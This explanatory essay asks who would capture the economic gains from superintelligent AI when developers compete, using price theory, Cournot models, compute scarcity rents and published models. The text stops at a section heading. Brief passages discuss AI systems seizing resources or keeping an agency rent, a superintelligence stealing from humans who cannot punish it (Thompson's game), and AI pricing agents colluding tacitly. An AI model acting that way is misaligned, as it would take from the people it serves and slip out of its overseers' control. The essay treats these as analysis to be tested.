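# Who would capture the economic gains from superintelligent AI if its developers compete

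## What it means to capture the surplus from a superintelligent system

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. (*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of racing to build one, defines it similarly.) Several developers, companies that train AI models and sell access to them or use them in-house, hope to build such systems. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into AI as a bet that whoever holds the most capable model will capture the value it creates. They think the bet is wrong, and price theory gives some reason for their doubt. A seller's earnings depend on the buyer's alternatives, so a hugely valuable product can earn its seller very little if somebody else sells one just as good.

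### One task, with one seller and with two

Suppose a contract review is worth $100 to a customer. A human professional charges $60 for it. An AI system does the job equally well using $5 of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

The surplus from a good or service is its value to the user minus the cost of the resources that go into it, so when the AI system does the review the surplus is $95. Consumer surplus is the part that buyers keep because they pay less than the good is worth to them. The $5 is the marginal cost, the cost of serving one more unit, and the markup is the amount by which the price exceeds it. (CORE Econ's *Glossary*, which accompanies a widely used textbook, calls that difference the profit margin and reserves "price markup" for the same difference as a share of the price. A $55 markup on a $60 price would be 92 per cent on that measure.)

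Before the AI system arrives, the customer pays $60 and keeps $40. Then one developer offers the AI review. It cannot charge $100, because the customer would go back to the professional at any price above $60. It can charge $60, or a cent less, and gain $55. The customer still keeps $40, so the developer captures the $55 of extra surplus that the new technology created.

Then a second developer offers an identical system. If the first charges $60, the second can charge $59 and take all the customers, and the first earns more by cutting its price to $58 than by selling nothing. The undercutting stops at $5, because below that each sale loses money, and the customer now keeps $95.

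| Who does the review | Price | Customer keeps | Seller keeps above resource cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | $60 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| One AI seller | $60 | $40 | $55 | $95 |
| Two identical AI sellers | $5 | $95 | $0 | $95 |

The first row assumes the professional's time is worth $60 in other work. If he would actually do the review for $45, he can cut his fee to $45 when the AI system arrives, which lowers the most a single seller can charge. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) includes a version of this effect in its model of a country that buys its AI from one foreign supplier. Firms adopt AI only if it beats their old way of working. As more of them adopt, the wages of displaced workers fall, the old way gets cheaper, and the supplier has to charge less to keep its customers. Under fairly broad conditions,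 the supplier does best by charging the highest price that still keeps them. It can charge both per use and for access, and if a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. A low price per task is therefore weak evidence that customers are keeping the surplus.

If a customer values a product at $v$ and buys it at price $P$ from a seller with marginal cost $c$, the customer gets $v - P$, the seller gets $P - c$, and the total is $v - c$. A change in price therefore moves money between buyer and seller without changing the total, provided that nobody's choices change. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), an experiment with AI systems that buy from two competing sellers, uses the same accounting but adds terms for the computation that goes into the choice.

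The price often does change whether people buy. Suppose the review is worth only $20 to a second customer. She never hired the professional, and she doesn't buy from the AI seller at $60 either. At $5 she buys and gains $15. If a single seller charges everyone $60, that $15 is lost, which economists call a deadweight loss. A single seller that could tell the two customers apart would charge her $20 and keep the $15. Total surplus would then be as high as under competition, but the seller would get all of the increase.

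Compute is only part of what a developer spends. Research and training are a fixed cost, which does not depend on the number of units sold. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that developers pay this cost before they know what the model will be worth commercially. If training cost $1 billion and the system will do 100 million reviews, training comes to $10 a review, so $10 of the single seller's $55 repays it.

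Whether the whole $55 counts as economic rent depends on whether the model has already been trained. Economic rent is payment to a seller or owner above what is needed to get them to supply something. Before training, the developer needs the prospect of $15 a review to go ahead, so $45 of a $60 price is rent. Once the model exists, the developer would keep serving customers for anything over $5, so all $55 is rent. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in a developer's accounts and still disagree about its rents. In the two-seller case, a price of $5 a review leaves each developer $1 billion out of pocket, so it is unclear why the second one would have entered.

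### Who could end up with a share

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson divides the world into three groups: AIs, the people who own them and the things they need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. If all three save and suffer theft at similar rates, he expects the AIs and the owners to gain wealth relative to everyone else as AI improves.

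Hanson's class of owners is too broad to show who captures the surplus. Developers and their investors sell the AI system's work, suppliers of compute sell to the developers, and owners of land and energy sell to the suppliers of compute, so one owner's cost is another's income. The $5 of compute in the example might consist of chips and power that cost only $2 to provide, in which case the compute supplier collects $3 of rent on every review, however the developers compete. The true surplus is then $98, and even perfect rivalry between developers leaves the customer with $95 of it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models when such a rent lasts. The rent fades if producers can substitute other inputs as the technology improves, and it persists if the available compute puts a hard limit on output.

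Many of the customers for AI are firms that use it to serve their own clients. A law firm that gets its reviews for $5 keeps the saving if its competitors cannot do the same, but if they all can, competition passes the saving on to clients. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect a good deal of the value to stay with firms that are unusually good at rebuilding their work around AI, because reorganisation is harder to copy than a subscription. However, in the model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), cheaper compute can lower the profits of firms between the model provider and consumers, even though it always raises the provider's profit and consumer surplus.

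People also need income to benefit from lower prices. Consumer surplus measures only what they gain on their purchases, so it leaves out the income they lose when they can no longer sell their work at the old price. A professional who used to earn $60 a review can buy one for $5, but if reviews were his living, the lower price does little to make up for his lost income. Hanson takes seriously a sudden shift in which most people can no longer earn a living wage, while those who own AIs or their inputs do well.

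The remaining claimant is the AI system. "Superintelligence will capture the gains" can mean either that a developer grows rich from owning the system or that the system itself ends up directing resources to ends of its own. In the one-seller case, the $55 goes to the developer's shareholders, whom economists call the residual claimants because they receive whatever is left after the company has paid its contractual costs. The system that did the review receives nothing, and the same is true of any system that only does what it is told, however intelligent it is and however much its owner earns.

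For the system to gain, it must have goals and control resources it can use to pursue them. It might legally own property, seize it, or keep part of the resources it handles because nobody can check its work closely (an agency rent). Any of these could leave the developer worse off along with everyone else, so a developer's profits do not show that its system is gaining anything, and the system could be harmful even if the developer is losing money.

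Competition would also reduce the system's own share. Hanson argues that the market wage of a free AI would stay close to subsistence because AIs are easy to copy. In the example, a system that owned itself and competed with identical copies to sell reviews would charge $5, spend the $5 on its own compute, and have nothing left.

### Two expectations

On one view, many organisations will supply systems of similar ability, and competition and law will press them to give customers more of what they want. Hanson calls this lawful capitalism and thinks it the most likely course. He expects change to be fast but mostly gradual, with few breakthroughs large enough to leave every competitor behind. Competition would then keep prices near cost. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reach a similar conclusion about the AI market of 2026. They argue that people may be willing to pay enormous sums to keep access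 to a leading model, but that competition between models of comparable quality keeps the price below that and leaves most of the new value with users. On this view, developers earn roughly an ordinary return on a risky investment, and the larger rents go to whoever supplies something that rivals cannot easily reproduce.

On the other view, one system gets so far ahead that no rival or customer can constrain it. The usual route is recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves its own design and turns a small lead into an immense one before anyone catches up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted far more of his book *Superintelligence* to a single dominant system than to many rivals, although *Superintelligence 17*, a commentary on his chapter about rival systems, cautions that this probably does not reflect a wider consensus. (Hanson debated the point at length with Eliezer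 Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in the debate collected by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues.) If the developer controls the system and the law still holds, the outcome is the one-seller row of the table, or possibly worse for the customer. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country that lets its own capacity wither may find it expensive to rebuild. Once the professionals have left the trade, $60 is no longer the ceiling, and the seller can raise the price towards $100 and take the $40 that the customer had before AI existed. If the developer does not control the system, prices may no longer matter.

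### The assumptions that separate them

Both views and the table assume that a seller who wants a customer's money has to offer her something for it rather than take it. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, drops this assumption in a simple game. A superintelligent system that places no weight on human welfare wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. The system does best by stealing without being punished, less well by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished. It moves first, and the humans then decide whether to punish. If they would lose less from punishing than from the theft, they will punish. The system can foresee this, so it buys. If they would lose more from punishing, they let the theft go, and the system steals.

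Thompson then considers systems that humans cannot punish. Where people can flee to rival systems, each system limits what it takes because taking more would drive them away. A system without rivals may still hold back if it values future gains, since ruined people would produce less for it to take later. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a system that humans can neither punish nor leave, and that gives no weight to the future. But people can avoid that outcome and still be far from keeping the surplus, and in his model they do progressively worse as these protections disappear. The model's payoffs are assumptions, and his precedents are bandits and autocrats. Evidence about AI in particular has to come from tests and incident records that show whether systems respect limits when breaking them would benefit the systems.

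The rivalry view also assumes that developers make their gains by selling. A developer could instead keep its best system to itself and use it to trade securities or design drugs, without ever offering customers its work for $5. Evidence on this comes from what developers release, what they hold back, and where their revenue comes from. These records show prices and sometimes costs, but never what the work was worth to the buyer. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* could calculate consumer surplus exactly because it assigned the values itself. In a real market, the records would show the same $5 of revenue whether the customer gained $95 or nothing.

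Two sellers also help the customer only if they compete. If both charge $60 and split 100 customers evenly, each makes $2,750 above the cost of compute, and the customers are no better off than with one seller. But each seller is tempted to undercut the other, because the first to drop to $59 makes $5,400. Human cartels often break down for this reason. AI systems that set prices might watch each other more closely and retaliate faster than people do, or might reach a high price without being told to. Experiments in which AI agents set prices against each other can test whether they do.

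Most of the argument depends on whether there will be several sellers of similar quality. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and prices fell over the same period. This is good evidence that firms are entering the market, but weaker evidence that the 47 are close substitutes. A customer whose task only the best model can do still faces one seller. Measured gaps in quality, and how long each lead lasts, are therefore more informative than the number of developers. Forecasts of who will profit depend heavily on how interchangeable the models are. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which studies how a country might tax the income of foreign AI owners, assumes a large and lasting rent at the outset and describes that rent as calibrated, not estimated. In the same simulations,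 the rent can erode once the leading models become interchangeable.

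## Theory: how rivalry between developers limits what each can charge

When two identical sellers of contract reviews undercut each other until the price falls to the $5 cost of compute, economists call this Bertrand competition, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In his model, two sellers are enough to produce this result, and adding more would not lower the price further. But the conditions are demanding. Customers must know both prices and be willing to switch suppliers to save a cent, each seller must be able to serve all the other's customers, and neither can expect the other to hold back from undercutting.

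In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the AI market of late 2024 came close to this. Users who compared the two top-ranked models on the same request preferred the higher-ranked one only about 55 per cent of the time, and many observers believed that prices barely covered running costs. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra had described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4.

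### What a quality lead is worth

Suppose the customer values the leader's review at $100 and the rival's at $90, and both cost $5 to run. The rival can't charge less than $5 without losing money, and at that price its review leaves her $85 better off. The leader has to leave her at least as well off, so it can charge at most $15. It then gains $10 per task, which is the difference in value between the two reviews, and she keeps $85 of the $95 surplus.

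More generally, let $v_L$ and $v_R$ be what the leader's and the rival's versions are worth to the customer, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ what they cost to run. The most the leader can charge is $c_R + (v_L - v_R)$. Its gain is that price minus its running cost, or $(v_L - c_L) - (v_R - c_R)$, which is the difference between the surpluses the two systems create.

Running costs therefore matter as much as quality. If the better review costs $12 in compute, the leader gains only $3. If it costs more than $15, the rival wins the customer despite offering a worse product.

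A developer's profit depends on how much more value its system produces than a rival's, not on the total value of the work. If a superintelligent system could do a research project worth $1 million, and a rival's system could do one worth $999,990 at the same running cost, the leader would earn only $10. However, a given percentage lead is worth more on a more valuable task. A 1 per cent lead on the same project could earn the leader $10,000.

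A rival that is far enough behind does not limit what the leader can charge. Hiring the human professional for $60 leaves the customer $40 better off, so a rival system's review must be worth more than $45 to offer her a better deal. If it is worth less, the leader charges $60, as it would with no rival.

Customers also differ in how much they care about the lead. Someone who wants a contract checked for typos may see no difference between the two systems, while a company signing a large merger may pay a great deal for the better one. The leader may then prefer to charge the company a high price and leave the other customer to the rival. The rival no longer has to match the leader's lowest possible price, so it can raise its own, and both sellers earn a markup.

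### How far a seller with market power raises its price

The single seller in the earlier example could charge $60 because the customer had the same fallback every time. Usually a higher price loses some sales and keeps others. The elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Under Lerner's rule, a seller maximizes profit by setting its price $P$ so that $(P - MC)/P = 1/\varepsilon$, where $MC$ is marginal cost. With an elasticity of 3, a third of the price is margin, so the price is one and a half times marginal cost.

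Several developers claim to want more than profit. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out what such a firm would charge as a monopolist. They replace the 1 in Lerner's rule with a number $M$, so that $(P - MC)/P = M/\varepsilon$.

$M$ starts at 1, which represents the profit motive. The firm subtracts the weight it gives to household welfare, because a lower price lets more people use the system. It adds a term for distribution, which is positive if the AI competes mainly with poor workers and negative if it competes mainly with rich ones, and a term for labour-market stability, which is positive whenever AI pushes wages below their old level. At $M = 1$ the firm charges what a pure profit-seeker would, and at $M = 0$ it charges marginal cost. Above 1 it charges more than the most profitable price, to slow the disruption.

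Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations. For each, they assumed that an AI system does the work at half the cost of a human, that the elasticity is 3, and that workers leave the exposed occupation at 4 per cent a year. Where a firm cared about welfare or stability, they assumed it would give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit.

| What the single seller cares about | Markup over marginal cost at first | Markup in the long run |
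|---|---|---|
| Profit | about 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | about 15% | 20% |
| Profit and labour-market stability | above 32%, highest where AI replaces low-paid workers | 50% |
| Profit, welfare, distribution and stability | 33% where AI replaces low-paid workers, 15% where it replaces high-paid ones | 20% |

The profit-seeker's markup rises over time because the AI system faces less competition from workers as they leave the trade. The concern for stability also fades as they leave, because the system can depress fewer people's wages.

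Concern for the poor adds only 0.1 percentage points to the markup on systems that replace the lowest-paid workers. The benefit of wider access grows with the amount of AI in use, but the number of workers in the occupation limits the wage loss. Low-paid workers also don't all live in poor households. The average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the best thing a developer with real market power can do for society is to refrain from using it, except perhaps in the first few years. A government that controlled the supply of AI and cared equally about welfare and stability would add at most 7 per cent to marginal cost at the start, and eventually nothing. They also argue against taxing AI to protect workers, because a monopolist already restricts its use. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council of Anthropic, one of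 the developers concerned. The argument against taxes would suit such a firm, but the advice to give up its markup would not.)

They also extend the rule to several identical firms that each choose how much to supply. The profit part of $M$ is then divided by the number of firms. With an elasticity of 3, the long-run markup for pure profit-seekers is 50 per cent with one seller, 20 per cent with two, 9 per cent with four and 3 per cent with ten. Adding one profit-seeking rival to a monopoly therefore lowers the price as much as persuading the monopolist to value $2 of public benefit the same as $1 of profit.

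Economists call this kind of rivalry Cournot competition. It lowers prices less than Bertrand competition does, and it suits sellers that must first build data centres and then sell what those can produce, because neither can quickly take all of the other's customers. Bertrand's model is a better fit when sellers have spare compute.

Social motives matter relatively more when there are several sellers. Once rivalry has pushed the price close to cost, cutting it further would expand access only slightly, so stability becomes the main reason to depart from the market price. But the formula assumes that every firm has the same motives. If only one firm limits its supply to protect workers, the others can supply what it withholds.

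### Monopoly and competition when AI replaces workers

By limiting supply, a monopolist keeps the price of AI high, which matters most to the people whose jobs AI can do. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares monopoly with competition in a model of a whole economy. In the model, some workers help to build AI, and AI can do the jobs of others exactly as well as they can. While employers use both AI and the workers it can replace, the price of a unit of AI work must equal those workers' wage, because otherwise employers would use only the cheaper one. When the price of AI falls, those workers' wage therefore falls too.

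Under competition, the price of AI equals the cost of making it. As AI becomes more productive, total output rises, wages fall for the workers AI can replace, and wages for the specialists who build AI rise faster than output. A monopolist charges more for AI and makes less of it, so it hires fewer specialists and displaces fewer workers. Total output stays below the competitive level. Before taxes, replaceable workers earn more under monopoly than under competition, and specialists earn less.

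Jackson and Kanik show that whether replaceable workers have reason to prefer a monopoly depends on government redistribution. Competition produces more in total, so a tax on the specialists' wages could pay for transfers that leave both groups better off than under monopoly.

When AI is only just worth using, the monopolist can charge almost no markup and makes almost no sales, so its profit, which is the product of the two, is small. But the wage cut affects every replaceable worker from the start. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profit is too small to compensate these workers until AI is nearly six times as productive as when employers first adopted it. Low early profits are therefore a poor guide to what a monopolist will eventually take. Even so, the monopolist never keeps all of the gain from an improvement in AI. During the transition, its markup rises proportionally less than AI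 productivity, so part of each gain reaches the rest of the economy as extra output.

Neither Jackson and Kanik's model nor Lehr and Restrepo's includes a fixed cost of training AI. In Jackson and Kanik's, twice as many workers make twice as much AI, so a developer can charge just enough to cover its costs and stay in business. They leave open whether monopoly profits would speed up AI development enough to make up for the output lost to monopoly pricing.

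### Who pays for training

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for training a general model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost of running it. The cost per task falls as sales grow, and falls further when the same model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays. They cite an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Spending on compute for leading models had been roughly tripling each year.

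At $5 a review, a developer recovers none of its training costs, so a second developer that expects a Bertrand price war stays out, and the first keeps charging $60. The fiercer the competition a newcomer expects, the less likely it is to enter. A second developer enters only if it expects to have a better product or a less aggressive rival.

Suppose sellers compete in the gentler Cournot way, and customers spend $16 billion in total on reviews whatever the price, so they buy more when reviews are cheaper. Each review costs $5 to run, and each seller must spend $1 billion on training. If there are n equal sellers, and at least two, the margin over running costs is then 1/n of the price. It is half the price with two sellers and a third with three.

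| Sellers | Price of a review | Each seller's sales | Left after running costs | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10.00 | $8.00 billion | $4.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| 3 | $7.50 | $5.33 billion | $1.78 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 4 | $6.67 | $4.00 billion | $1.00 billion | $0 |
| 5 | $6.25 | $3.20 billion | $0.64 billion | –$0.36 billion |

Four sellers survive, each charging a third more than it costs to run a review. They make no profit because the whole markup goes toward recovering the cost of training. If a regulator responded to the markup by forcing the price down to the $5 running cost, each seller would lose the $1 billion it spent on training, and none would have a reason to train another model.

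High profits among the surviving developers can also overstate what developers earn as a group. Suppose eight developers each spend $1 billion on training and only four produce a model that anyone wants. For developers to break even on average, each winner must earn $2 billion above its running costs. The four winners would then each report a profit of $1 billion, but the other four would each lose $1 billion, so the eight together would make no profit.

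### Why a growing market can stay concentrated

A larger market has room for more sellers, but their number grows more slowly than sales. If sales quadruple to $64 billion and training still costs $1 billion, the number of sellers the market can support only doubles, to eight, and the price falls to about $5.71.

But developers choose how much to spend on training, and a bigger market makes them want to spend more. The economist John Sutton built a theory of concentrated industries on this point. Suppose sales in the example grow tenfold, to $160 billion, while the four sellers each keep spending $1 billion on training. Each now has $10 billion left after running costs. Suppose also that customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar, and that improving a model by 1 per cent raises its training cost by 4.5 per cent.

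A seller that improves its model by 10 per cent then raises its share of sales from 25 to about 30 per cent. This leaves it with about $14.6 billion after running costs, and the improvement adds only about half a billion dollars to its training costs. Its rivals have the same incentive, so they all spend more until each pays $10 billion for training and makes no profit. The market still has room for only four sellers, and the price is still $6.67.

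On these assumptions, the number of sellers that survive depends on how steeply costs rise with quality, not on the size of the market. If a 1 per cent improvement cost only 1 per cent more, sellers would have such a strong incentive to outspend their rivals that only two could survive. If it cost about 16 per cent more, ten could survive. Customers gain from the competition because they get a much better review for $6.67. The money that the sellers might have kept goes to suppliers of compute and to scarce researchers.

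Korinek and Vipra also argue that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support. This pushes the industry towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. But better models enlarge the market, and they thought it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster. In the example, if training costs triple every year, sales must also triple every year for four sellers to survive.

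Lower prices do not always benefit customers when quality depends on spending. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models two application firms that pay to adapt one provider's model with their own data. If they compete harder on price, each earns less from having a better product, so it spends less on adapting the model. Policies that increase price competition benefit consumers only when compute or data preparation is expensive. Policies that increase competition on quality always benefit consumers, but they shift profit from the application firms to the model provider.

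### How the market could tip

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. In those markets, a first mover attracted many entrants hoping to earn monopoly rents, and the firms lost money for years. After a shake-out, one or a few survivors earned those rents. A price war among AI developers could therefore still be followed by high prices.

Some of the forces that pushed platform markets toward one dominant firm are weaker in AI. Economies of scale are just as large, but one person gains little when another starts using the same chatbot. The effect of user data is somewhere in between. A developer with more users collects more training data, which may improve its model and attract still more users. But Korinek and Vipra say user data is not the main source of better models. They also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that data can even favour the developer that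 is behind, if each additional batch adds much less than the one before.

The paper also notes that AI developers, unlike the platforms, can use their best internal models to build the next ones faster, a milder form of recursive self-improvement. Whether this widens a developer's lead depends on how quickly AI research gets harder.

A developer can also charge more if its customers would find it costly to switch. Suppose that changing developer would cost a law firm the equivalent of $4 a review, because it would have to retrain staff and rebuild software. Its present supplier can then charge $9 with no quality lead, and $19 with the $10 lead. But developers can anticipate this, and they will compete to sign the firm up. If the firm buys one review now and one later, they will offer the first for $1 so that they can charge $9 for the second, which brings the average price back to $5.

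Developers never bid in this way for customers who signed up when there was only one seller. Switching costs therefore benefit early developers most. Korinek and Vipra report that products from OpenAI and from Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue in November 2024, after several rivals had nearly matched its models. Services that offer several developers' models for one fee would lower switching costs, as would common technical standards. A sufficiently capable AI system might also do most of the work of moving a customer to a competing system.

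### Control of distribution and compute

A developer with a weaker model can still have an advantage if it sells other software that customers use. Google and Microsoft, for example, have built AI into office software that many firms already pay for. If the included model is adequate, those firms will compare a rival's price with paying nothing extra.

Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of the supply chain, can also change the price limit directly. The leader can charge at most its rival's running cost plus the quality gap. If the leader also owns the data centres its rival uses and raises the rival's compute bill from $5 to $12 a review, the leader's maximum price rises from $15 to $22, although neither product has changed. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models of its own. Korinek and Vipra warned that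 Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

Integration can lower prices too. Suppose compute costs $2 to provide, and a single supplier sells it to a single developer. Each faces demand with an elasticity of 3. The supplier charges the developer $3, and the developer charges customers $4.50. If the two merge, they add one markup instead of two and charge customers $3. Such a merger is most dangerous when other developers depend on the same supplier. If they can buy equally good compute elsewhere, the merged company has little power to hurt them.

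### When few sellers decline to compete

High training costs leave only a few sellers, who may find it easy to avoid a price war. In the earlier example, two sellers that both charged $60 made $2,750 each, and one that cut its price to $59 made $5,400. Suppose they set prices repeatedly, and any cut sets off a permanent price war at $5. A firm that cuts its price gains $2,650 at once but loses $2,750 in every later round. Each seller therefore does better by keeping its price at $60 if it values a dollar in the next round at more than about 49 cents today.

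With ten sellers, each makes only $550 at the high price, and the threshold rises to about 90 cents. If sellers can observe each other's prices every day, the next round is only a day away, and almost any firm meets the threshold. The sellers can then keep the price high without making an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to address under competition law, which mainly targets agreements.

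This shows that either a high or a low price can last, but the theory doesn't determine which one sellers will reach. Frequent new models and private discounts for large customers make a high price harder to maintain, because a seller can't easily tell whether its rival has cut its price.

### Which conditions favour a lasting first-mover profit

Theory gives more support to a market with a few developers, noticeable markups and modest average profits than to monopoly or perfect competition. Training is too expensive for the market to support many sellers, and imitation shrinks each one's lead. A first mover can still earn much higher profits if its advantage lasts long enough.

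At $10 a review, a leader has to sell 100 million reviews to recover $1 billion of training. If a rival catches up after 50 million, the leader loses half its investment even though it was never behind. If it stays ahead for 500 million, it makes a $4 billion profit. In November 2024 the case for quick imitation looked strong because Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, but it is weaker evidence of easy entry if the spending required triples every year.

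The best free alternative may matter more than the number of surviving developers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Companies that host the model did not pay to train it, so competition between them can push its price down to the cost of compute. If an open-weight model can do the $90 review, the leader can earn no more than $10 a task, even if no other developer sells a closed model.

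A company that gives its models away must still pay to train each new one. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give its models away because it earned its money from advertising and because its early models were not good enough to sell against the leaders'. A company whose model had caught up would have more reason to charge for it.

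## Theory: why the gains move to whatever stays scarce

All the price limits so far depend on the assumption that anyone can buy as much compute as they want at $5 a review. That assumption also fixes what a copy of the AI system can earn.

### What one more copy earns

Suppose one copy does one review an hour. While customers still pay $60, anyone who can start another copy gains $55 an hour by doing so. People keep starting copies until the price of a review falls to $5, when each copy earns only what it costs to run. The supply of human professionals can't grow like this, because each one needs years of training and the number of people is limited.

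A better system earns more only until anyone can copy it. If a new version does ten reviews an hour on the same compute, copying drives the price of a review down to 50 cents, and each copy earns $5 an hour again. Customers get the whole benefit of the improvement. A developer that controls who may copy its model can keep the price higher and collect the extra money itself.

Hanson puts copyable workers into a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early version of which he announced as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). Labour in the model is $L = H + U$, the number of human workers plus the number of machines that can replace them. Investors can build as many machines as they like at the going price of computers, $P$, and they keep building until a machine's wage only just repays them. If $I$ is the interest rate and $d$ is the rate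 at which computer prices fall, this happens when

$$\text{wage} = (I + d)\,P$$

The wage has to cover interest on the purchase price and the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. If computer prices halve every two years, $d$, the rate at which they fall, is about 35 per cent a year. At 5 per cent interest, a $10,000 machine must then earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later a new machine costs $5,000 and the wage is $2,000. In the formula, the wage does not depend on how much the worker produces, because higher productivity leads investors to build more machines until the wage is back where it was. Humans who do the same work get the same wage, which Hanson says could fall below what a human needs to live on.

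Total output meanwhile grows very fast. With parameters that Hanson calls conservative, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. On those figures the machine workforce doubles about every ten months, so income per worker keeps falling. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until people can barely feed themselves. (He also cited a projection, with large uncertainties, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. It has not, but the wage argument doesn't depend on the date.)

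Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* applies the argument to uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Most workers in the book are copies of a small number of exceptionally able people, and they still earn little more than it costs to run them.

An AI system that owned itself would be in the same position, and might also start out in debt. Hanson notes that whoever pays to create a machine worker must get the money back, either by owning the machine or by lending it the cost of its creation. To grow rich, the system would need something its copies lack, such as savings, land or an exclusive legal right. Humans could also do well in Hanson's model through what they own. If they keep a fixed share of all capital, and the law still protects it, their income per head can rise quickly even as wages collapse.

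### When compute runs short

Now suppose 100 customers each want a review, many developers offer identical systems, and there is only enough compute for 40 AI reviews. The other 60 customers have to hire a professional at $60. If a developer offered the AI review at $20, all 100 would want it, and those who missed out would offer more. The price would stop rising at $60, because customers would then be equally willing to hire a professional.

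The developers make nothing. Each would rather pay $59 for a review's worth of compute than leave it to a rival, so they bid the price up to $60. The owner of the compute, who spends $5 to provide it, keeps $55. A single developer would have taken that same $55, so competition between developers has only moved it to the owner of the compute. The customer still keeps the $40 she had before AI existed.

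Economists call the $55 a scarcity rent, which David Ricardo described for fertile land in the early nineteenth century. A monopolist earns its rent by holding back supply, but a scarcity rent can arise even when every seller supplies all it can. If 40 different owners each had compute for one review, each could still charge $60. Splitting up the developers or the owners of compute therefore does not lower the price as long as capacity stays the same.

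Extra capacity lowers the price. With compute for 99 reviews the price is still $60, and with compute for 101 it falls to $5. Real customers differ in what they would pay, so the drop would be less abrupt. Ownership affects whether anyone builds that extra capacity. A single owner with compute for 99 reviews makes $5,445 above cost and would make nothing with compute for 101, so it has good reason to stop building. With many small owners, each gains by adding a little more as long as the price is above cost.

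Customers can benefit before the shortage ends if AI pushes down the professionals' fee. Suppose there are exactly 100 professionals, each willing to do a review for as little as $45, who have been getting $60 because none of them were idle. When AI takes over 40 reviews, 40 professionals lose their customers, and competition for the remaining 60 reviews drives the fee down to $45. The price of an AI review has to fall to $45 too. Every customer saves $15, including those who still hire a person, but the total saving of $1,500 comes entirely from the professionals. The new surplus is $40 on each of the 40 AI reviews, and the owners of compute take all of it.

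Contract reviews also compete with other uses of the same chips. If a drug company would pay $80 for the compute that one review needs, the compute goes to drug design and people go back to reviewing the contracts.

### What Restrepo's model ties wages to

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. His two main assumptions are that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and that the total amount of compute grows without limit. He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical tasks, where "compute" also covers energy, and social tasks, where he argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that people and compute each earn what they add to output.

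Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level while everything else expands. Energy production may be bottleneck work, and live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with growth in the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with humans.

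A worker's wage then equals the value of the compute she saves. If it takes 10 units of compute to do what an engineer does in an hour, and each unit would add $3 to output elsewhere, she earns $30 an hour. People in the remaining human-only jobs earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

Wages therefore stop growing with the economy. Suppose the whole workforce is equivalent to 1,000 units of compute and AI shares in all the work. If the economy also has 1,000 units of compute, workers receive half of all income and the owners of compute receive the other half. If it has 99,000 units, workers receive 1 per cent, although nobody's pay has fallen.

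That limit is a long way off on Restrepo's figures. He puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations a second, and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$, so existing computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would take about 80,000 times as much capacity, even on the lower figure for the brain. This is a crude comparison, because an AI system may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do a particular job.

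Who earns scarcity rents during the transition depends on whether compute or algorithms develop more slowly. If the algorithms are ready before there is enough compute to run them, compute starts out very valuable and its price falls as capacity grows, while total wages rise. If compute is plentiful but algorithms lag, workers whose skills AI still lacks can earn a large premium until AI learns the last task they could move to.

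Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his result that nearly all income goes to the owners of compute doesn't show how much of that income is rent and how much is the payment needed to get somebody to build data centres.

### What changes when capital can grow

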